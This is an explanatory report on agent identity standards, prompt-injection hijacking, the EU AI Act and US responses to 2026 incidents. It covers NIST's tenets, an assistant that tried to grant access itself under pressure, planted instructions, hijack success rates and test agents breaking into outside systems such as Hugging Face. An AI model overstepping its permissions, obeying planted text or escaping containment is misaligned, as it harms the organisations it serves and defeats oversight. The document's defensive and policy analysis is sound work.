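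Respondents to NIST's request for information largely agreed on identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation as supporters of giving agents their own credentials and narrow permissions that can be revoked at machine speed. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial reason to want this. Respondents also considered NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

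CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before the comments were due. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* attributes the launch to a concern that businesses may be slow to adopt agents if people do not trust them or if agents cannot work with one another's systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars.

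1. **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can develop further. It also works to keep the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies.
2. **Community-led protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that stop agent protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation pays for the development and security of open-source projects.
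3. **Research.** NIST studies how to authenticate agents and tests their security. The results are meant for the people who design protocols and for consumers comparing products.

Under this plan, NIST does preparatory work for companies and standards bodies, which write the standards. One of its stated aims is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Safety appears mostly as a condition for wider use.

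### The concept paper and the 600 emails

The concept paper on agent identity came from a different part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In the paper, Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agents and asked what it should cover. Their questions included basic ones about how AI agents differ from other software agents, what information an agent's identity must include, and what support companies saw for new protocols such as MCP.

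Most of the candidate technologies were already familiar. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists MCP and OAuth alongside OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one service through another, and SPIFFE, which gives programs identities of their own. The firm also notes that the project did not aim to identify or manage agents from untrusted outside sources, although later stages might. Outside agents are the harder problem, because a company can give its own agents whatever credentials it likes, but a shop has to deal with agents that strangers run. Academic proposals for agent identifiers were mainly about outside agents.

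NIST received more than 600 emails in response, from banks, health care organisations, cloud companies, identity and security firms, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a slide presentation by the head of NIST's AI standards division, respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols, show how agents can work across organisations that do not fully trust each other, and deal with permissions that pass from one agent to another. Some were concerned with agents inside a company, others with agents that consumers use or outsiders own. The OpenID Foundation's group on AI identity, in its answer to CAISI, described a gap between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have installed.

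NIST's August post *Back to the Future* used the comments to warn about five common habits, including sharing passwords and asking people for too many approvals. The other three concern what an agent carries and where it runs.

Many developers give an agent a long-lived API key, a string of characters that grants access to an online service. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and developers often leave keys readable in configuration files and logs. NIST's specialists recommend short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. They also recommend proof of possession, which requires the sender to show that it holds a matching secret, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

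Another habit is giving agents broad access because narrow access takes effort to set up. An agent may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected it to use. In the worst case, it deletes a whole dataset. The last habit is running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the company has no central list of its agents. NIST's specialists suggest running local agents in a closed environment that limits their access.

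They concede that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or people will keep handing over their passwords. A reader from Atsign, a company with its own identity system for agents, made the point more sharply in the comments, writing that each bad habit exists because it was the fastest way to get an agent working and that guidance does not fix that.

### The ten tenets

NIST published the ten tenets on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post by Harold Booth, Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. They cover both consumer and business uses. The nine requirements below come from Biometric Update's summary, which describes the tenets together instead of one by one. They therefore do not match NIST's list item for item, and one row may cover more than one tenet.

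| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| An identity of its own | Systems can tell the agent apart from the people and programs it works for |
| Traceability | An investigator can follow the agent's identity back to whoever launched it |
| Delegation | The agent acts with authority that someone passed to it, not with a borrowed login |
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task needs |
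| Temporary and revocable access | Permissions run out, and the organisation can cancel them sooner |
| Human involvement | A person takes part when the stakes rise |
| Separate policy | What the agent may do is fixed apart from what it decides to try |
| Deterministic access decisions | The same request under the same rules always gets the same answer |
| A tamper-evident record | The agent cannot alter the log of its own actions, and any change to it shows |

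Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets in proportion to risk, which depends on the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can access. An agent that sorts support tickets would have different arrangements from one that changes a company's servers. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, works through both cases. His test is whether the agent works for the whole company or does a task for a single employee.

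The ticket agent handles every customer's tickets and belongs to no particular employee, so it runs under its own name. It may read the queue but change only the labels and routing. The server agent usually works for one engineer, so each of its requests carries that engineer's identity as well as its own. Thakker would let it propose and test a change, but applying the change would require a separate permission and the same review as a human's work. He rules out lending the agent the engineer's login, because the logs could then no longer show which of them had acted.

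### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone steers into using its wide powers for the wrong party, without needing to break into anything. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried within seconds to grant the access itself.

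The column then gives the example of an employee, Emily, who needs to see a dashboard about a customer called Acme. The example can be extended to a colleague, Ben, who does not work on Acme and has no right to its figures. The company has given its assistant a shared administrator account because that was the quickest way to get it running. Ben tells the assistant that he is covering for the Acme team and needs the dashboard tonight. The analytics system would block Ben, but it accepts the administrator account, so he gets in. The log shows a change by an administrator and does not mention Ben.

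NIST's answer combines four of the requirements, because each of them leaves a hole that another has to close.

The first change is to delegation. The assistant gets its own identity in place of the administrator account, and every request also carries the identity of the person who made it. Under Thakker's rule, the assistant can do only what both it and that person are allowed to do. Ben has no right to the dashboard, so the assistant can't give him access even if he says he is covering for the team. An extension of OAuth called Token Exchange already lets a system record both identities.

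Delegation does not protect Emily, who does have rights. Suppose she asks the assistant to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to share the Acme figures with an outsider. If Emily and the assistant are both allowed to share dashboards, the sharing request passes the test that stopped Ben.

Least privilege removes that weakness by limiting the permissions the assistant holds at any moment. In the column's design, Emily confirms what she wants, and the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard, and one permitted action, submitting a request for viewing access. The permission works once and expires if nobody uses it. Sharing figures with an outsider is a different action, so the permission does not cover it. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express a permission this narrow.

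If the assistant's own language model decided what goes into the permission, the planted text could cause it to write a broader one. The company therefore keeps its policy in a separate system that the assistant cannot edit. Under that policy, only people assigned to Acme may ask to see Acme's dashboard, and the system checks whether Emily is assigned to Acme before the assistant submits anything.

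The check has to be deterministic, because a persuasive message might also sway a second language model acting as the judge. An ordinary program compares the request with the record field by field and gives the same answer each time. Ben's deadline doesn't affect the outcome because there is no field for it.

The scheme also depends on knowing that Emily herself confirmed the request. If the agent can press the approval button, the record does not prove that she did, so for riskier requests the column recommends a confirmation the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. The four controls also do not catch mistakes within the permission Emily gives. If she confirms the wrong one of two Acme dashboards, every check will pass.

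Many security teams put a proxy between the agent and outside services to add credentials to each request, so the agent never holds them and cannot leak them. Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy. If all the agents share one credential behind the proxy, they also look identical in the logs. He wants the proxy to check which agent is making the request and to send requests only to approved destinations.

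### Why guardrails are not enough

Guardrails are the training, instructions and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful actions. Biometric Update quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient". One reason is that they work by probability, so the same model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another, whereas a program that compares two account numbers gives the same result every time it compares the same two.

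The other reason, according to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, is that guardrails act too late, because once an agent holds a long-lived credential, the company relies on the model to protect it every time. An agent that never receives the credential cannot reveal it. The article draws on tests by Okta, which sells this alternative, but NIST's own measurements support the same conclusion.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how often attackers could take over an agent with planted text. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The strongest attack already known succeeded in 11 percent of trials. After testers developed new attacks against that model, the best succeeded in 81 percent. In another part of the study, the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, and the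 average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

The first pair of numbers shows that a company that had tested its agent only against known attacks would have wrongly thought it fairly safe. The second pair matters because attackers can usually try again. If a guardrail stopped 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, as the study's figures show. If they were, a 57 percent success rate would have become almost certain success after 25 tries, so the model must have resisted some of the hijackings fairly consistently.

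Those results come from a model that is now two years old, and newer ones may well do better. The argument is less affected, because an attacker who can retry still has some chance against a model that fails less often. *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to the concept paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, takes the reasoning further with a system that ties authorisation to what the user intended. Planted instructions may still mislead the model, but they do not change what the system will authorise. The foundation reports near-perfect resistance to prompt injection on standard benchmarks. That is easier to achieve when the user's intention is clear, such as paying one bill, than when the user asks an agent to sort out a month's correspondence.

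Strict limits on access also create what SC Media calls a catch-22, because an agent with very little access is safe but cannot do its job. Guardrails are still useful for actions that an agent's permissions allow, such as sending a rude email.

### What the technology cannot do yet

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. The August post is more specific about where the gaps are.

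| Need | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linking a consumer's agent to the consumer | The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early phases of work on this |
| Shrinking permissions as they pass along a chain of agents | A specification called Transaction Tokens is exploring how to do it |
| Identifying programs across several systems | An emerging standard, WIMSE, adds to existing ones |
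| Running agents on employees' own computers | Specialists have not settled on a standard method |
| Designing human approval that people don't click through | There may be no standard, and best practices are still forming |

Schlenoff wrote in the mid-2026 slides that "No consensus standards yet exist for agents". A consensus standard is one that a recognised body adopts through an open process in which interested parties can take part and object. OAuth went through such a process, but its designers wrote it for software in general. In June, China produced a national standard for connecting agents, but companies elsewhere have no obligation to follow it. Schlenoff also called governance methods from the era of predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents.

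NIST's final product will be a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, not a consensus standard. It will include example systems, their architecture, instructions for building them and lessons from the NCCoE's laboratory, which will use commercially available products. Before that, NIST intends to write a project description that sets the scope and the technologies, then run demonstrations in business and consumer settings. A security team could copy the resulting designs, and a customer could ask a supplier to follow them, but the guide will not serve as a certification for agents. NIST also plans to share what it learns with standards bodies.

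The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on the concept paper and still accepts new comments. Anyone who wants to advise on the project can apply to join the NCCoE's "community of interest".

### Disagreement about the foundation

The tenets assume that existing security tools can be extended to agents. Kalyanasundaram (2026), who works at the software company WSO2, likewise argues that the identity community should extend its standards for delegated access, which it has spent twenty years strengthening, instead of building separate infrastructure for agents.

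The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, tried to extend a list of identity risks to agents but ended up writing a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Agents have no fixed location and may exist for a few seconds or indefinitely, and anyone can copy them at scale. The group also worries about "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions and level of trust stay the same. Kantara's position conflicts less with Kalyanasundaram's than it appears to, because Kantara was listing risks and Kalyanasundaram was choosing protocols. The tenets require permissions to expire, which would also give a company a regular chance to notice drift.

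The Decentralized Identity Foundation has a more basic objection, that systems which decide access by identity are bad at sharing and should instead require proof that the request is authorised. It wants delegations that work between organisations which neither trust each other nor share information, and that always name someone responsible. Emily's single-use permission goes some way towards this, because it depends on the request matching the record. The difference would be clearest in the case the concept paper left out. A shop that has never heard of a customer's agent learns little from its name, but could act on proof that the customer had approved a purchase of $180.

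A reader of the August post raised a problem that neither approach solves. An agent receives its authority and then switches tools, calls another agent or finds a different data source. Each step may be valid by itself while the whole task drifts from what the person intended. The single-use permission addresses this by covering only one step, but a task with two hundred steps would need two hundred permissions, and asking a person to approve each one would bring back the approval fatigue that NIST warns about.

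The tenets also apply only to the credentials that an organisation gives its own agents. NIST's specialists write that even a tightly limited agent may find orphaned credentials from a forgotten account and use them to gain more access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found working credentials there. NIST's separate practices for such incidents also appeared in October, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave the victim organisations dangerously exposed.

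## The EU AI Act applied to agents

A company that breaks the European Union's AI Act risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas one that ignores NIST's guidance faces no such penalty. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that lawmakers modelled its checks on product safety law and added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It has no category for AI agents, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so it covers them through its rules for models and its rules for systems.

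### Duties on models and duties on systems

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Under the Act, the provider of a model or system is the company that puts it on the market, usually the developer. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model has "systemic risk" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

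A model becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act's requirements for a system depend mainly on what its provider intends it for. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. It also requires disclosure when a system talks to people or generates content. It sets no requirements for other systems. While preparing the proposal, the European Commission estimated that these would make up 85 percent of all AI systems.

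Most agents come under the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

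*EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition of an AI system might miss agents' autonomous actions. The definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and deleting a file is arguably an action, not an output. However, the definition's list of outputs is open-ended and includes decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so a model's decision to call a file-deleting tool seems to fit.

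### Classifying three agents

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety part of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device. Or its intended use may be one of the specific uses that Annex III of the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission would apply these tests. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

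An agent that writes and tests software is the easiest to classify. Programming is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the agent is not high-risk, even if it works for days without supervision and could delete a customer's database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that classification depends on an agent's application domain, not its architecture. But if a customer adapts the agent to rate its own programmers for promotion, the new use is on the list. The customer then takes on the provider's duties because it has made the system high-risk.

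A recruitment agent might search professional networks, rank the people it finds, write to those it ranks highest and book interviews. Annex III covers recruitment, and the draft guidelines give a very similar sourcing tool as an example of a high-risk system. The provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by leaving the final choice to a person. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change what a system is for, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

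Splitting an agent into several doesn't avoid the high-risk rules either. The Act exempts tools that only perform narrow procedural tasks and don't influence the decision, such as scheduling interviews. A provider might therefore try to sell one agent for scheduling, another for reading CVs and a third for ranking. In a passage that mentions agentic AI by name, the draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

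A general assistant can do both jobs, and its provider may not know which one a customer has in mind. MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thinks the Act covers agents mainly as systems of this kind. Under the draft guidelines, whether the assistant is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it in advertising, contracts, instructions and technical documents. It is high-risk if these describe it as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist applicants.

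Read literally, the draft would make many general assistants high-risk. Their providers would have to meet the requirements for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and any other listed use they had not excluded. Testing one product for all of these uses would be expensive, so most providers would probably rewrite their documents to exclude them.

The assistant could still rank applicants after the documents were rewritten. A café owner with one vacancy could paste in twenty CVs and ask for the best five. The owner might then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties designed for software companies. It is unclear whether a single request modifies an assistant's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibility.

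The draft is also open to challenge in court. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse separately, but the Commission would give weight to whether a high-risk use is "reasonably foreseeable". A provider could argue that this turns foreseeable misuse into intended use.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the Commission's pages and, for the Omnibus, from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

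| Date | What starts to apply | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans | No agent may exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | The provider of an agent's underlying model must document it |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the model rules | An agent that chats with customers must make clear that it is AI |
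| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, and content marking for older systems | An agent that was already on sale in August must mark the images it generates |
| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | The recruitment agent needs risk management, logs, human oversight and registration in an EU database |
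| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | High-risk duties for regulated products | The same requirements reach an agent inside a medical device |

The high-risk duties will not apply to the recruitment agent for another year. They were delayed because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Even after December 2027, systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly. An agent whose provider regularly replaces its model may soon lose that exemption.

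The transparency duty already affects many agents. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) quotes Virkkunen naming AI agents among the systems that interact with people. For example, the provider of an agent that telephones restaurants must design it to disclose that it is AI, unless this is obvious. However, the duty protects people, so it doesn't seem to cover an agent that fills in an airline's web form with nobody at the other end.

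### Drafting the code of practice

The Act states the duties on general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, organised the drafting but had independent experts write the code. It chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs and divided the work among four groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Background |
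|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert | Computer scientist; law professor |
| Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist and Turing Award winner |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Former member of the European Parliament, then at Stanford |

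Two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-written *Visibility into AI Agents* with Chan.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, which opened with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. They included AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected written comments on each. They also held separate workshops with companies that build general-purpose models. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began. It has 10 commitments on safety and security, down from 16 in the third draft, but one commitment can contain several measures, so the lower number doesn't by itself show that the code became weaker.

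The code is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined to in July 2025. The Commission used a similar method for a second code, on marking AI-generated content, which had more than 180 signatories by August 2026.

### What the code asks about agents

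The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must look for risks arising from their model's capabilities and always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, they decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

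Several parts of the code concern agents directly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers must test models in ways that show what they can do in practice, including with tools and other software attached. A question-and-answer test would therefore not be enough for a model that customers will use to run long tasks. This requirement addresses part of the gap between model tests and agent tests that the AI Agent Index recorded. The code also lists collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that providers should consider.

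The code's examples of safeguards include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as identification, communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Chan and colleagues had proposed similar measures. Providers may choose other safeguards that suit the risk, so the code leaves open most of the questions about identity that NIST has been working on.

The code also covers how companies organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving independent assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements could determine whether anyone has the authority and means to stop an agent test that is going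 wrong.

### The scientific panel and the AI Office

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in universities, and all serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The panel advises on classifying models and on tools and benchmarks for evaluating them. The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, from Oxford's computer science department.

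The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its investigative powers after informing the board that represents member states, but it doesn't have to act. The panel cannot inspect or fine a company itself.

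The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures, and require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

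*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the safety unit has more than 40, most with technical backgrounds. The numbers may reflect different dates or ways of counting. By either count, a few dozen people have to check the work of companies with thousands of employees, so the AI Office depends heavily on outside experts and on what those companies report.

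The Commission has started with requests for information. Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* describes the first reported use of the new powers, in which the Commission asked about security, safety and copyright. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, after agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She adds that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

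Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such incidents, because it applies only to models already on the market and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. If a court rejected the official's reading, the Act would not cover the kind of incident the panel met to discuss unless the model was already on the market.

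The AI Office supervises compliance with the Act's bans and transparency rules for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's own agent, and a national authority would supervise a small company's agent built on an OpenAI model. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance.

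Critics want the Commission to move faster. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their computing use and test results.

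### Whether the Act is enough for agents

Supporters of the Act's approach can point out that it doesn't depend on defining agents. A recruitment system is high-risk whether it follows fixed rules or plans its own steps, so a provider gains nothing by changing the technology or the label. A legal definition of agents could also become outdated or leave gaps, as the learning clause in the New South Wales guide shows.

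The drawback of this neutrality is that it relies on a fixed list of uses. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within its eight areas, which do not include ordinary shopping or travel booking. Under the Act, the travel assistant with a $700 limit would therefore be subject to transparency duties but not required to stay within the limit. Consumer law covers some of these cases, and the EU wants to strengthen it with a Digital Fairness Act.

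Anthropic's experiment with an office vending machine, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would also fall outside the high-risk rules. Claude ran the machine as an agent, selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at *The Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. It's reasonable to leave a vending machine out of the rules, but the same weakness would matter more in an agent that manages a small firm's purchasing, which is not on the high-risk list either.

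Even for high-risk agents, the qualities the Act requires may be a poor fit. One is accuracy, which presupposes a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency against fairness, so no single decision is plainly correct. They think the Act's requirement of robustness, meaning resilience to errors and unexpected conditions, comes closer to what agents need. Technical standards could define robustness through tests of whole tasks, but developers still find it hard to make agents robust.

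Another argument for the Act is that it covers the models that agents run on. Most agents in the 2025 index run on three companies' models, so duties on those companies affect most of the market. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that some risks are best handled in the model. For example, it's more reliable to stop a model from reproducing private training data than to ask every agent developer to filter it out. But the maker of a model can't foresee every combination of tools, permissions and instructions. A safe model connected to a shared administrator account could still give Ben the Acme dashboard.

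Companies further down the chain therefore need information from the model's provider, and the Omnibus strengthened their position in one case. When a customer turns a general system into a high-risk one and becomes its provider, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. A provider that excludes high-risk uses to keep its general assistant off the high-risk list would also avoid having to help the café owner. This gives providers a strong reason to write such exclusions, which leave the high-risk duties with the party least able to test the assistant.

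Some of this may change before the high-risk duties begin. The Commission can use its guidelines on responsibility to decide when a customer becomes a provider, and could exempt a one-off request. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed whether to advise on agents.

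## US measures after agents broke into outside systems in 2026

The incidents that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about also put pressure on the US government, which had no equivalent of the AI Act. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies were testing reached the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Nobody knows how often this happened. One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. But Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes that summer.

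Outside researchers helped with the investigations, including people from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known groups like these instead of hiring established incident response firms. Those firms have more experience tracing break-ins, but they may have less experience working out why a language model did something.

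The government's main responses were a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies in September and a set of ten voluntary practices from three agencies in October.

### The accord of 29 September

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control. The table is based on the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

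| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they don't hack into systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls and monitoring work |
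| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure problems get fixed |

If an agent under test starts sending messages to another company, the controls should detect and stop it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why and get them repaired, and the auditor should later confirm that the repair worked. The groups responsible for these steps all report to the board committee, which makes it harder for any one of them to hide a failure.

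However, everyone in this arrangement works for the company or takes its money. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the accord sets no common testing method. Two auditors could therefore check quite different things and both approve. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but those accountants must follow common standards that a regulator can enforce. The accord's signatories only agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

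Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It had no dates for two months, until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
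|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The auditors have no deadline. If a company hires one in the last week of December and its board committee meets in January, the directors may have little from the auditor to review.

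### Comparison with the 2023 pledges

The accord resembles the promises that many of the same companies made to President Joe Biden in July 2023, as Sanger (2026) notes. Then too, the companies agreed to monitor themselves and build layers of protection against misuse. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough, and so followed them with an executive order. Trump overrode that order after taking office. Buchanan has also consulted for Anthropic, which makes his call for the government to act again more notable, since Anthropic would have to obey any new rules. (It would also benefit if the rules bound its competitors.)

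*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, found that the July 2023 pledges left significant room for improvement in three areas: company governance, pre-release reviews based on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after release. The new accord partly addresses governance by involving the board, and its controls apply after release as well as during training. But none of its four layers commits a company to hold back a model that does badly in an assessment, and it has no plan for responding to incidents.

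Sanger thinks the accord goes further than the 2023 pledges in one respect, because the companies agreed to bring outside experts into their development process with the power to blow the whistle. He compares them to the international inspectors who visit nuclear sites. But in the quoted text, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives them a right to warn the government or the public.

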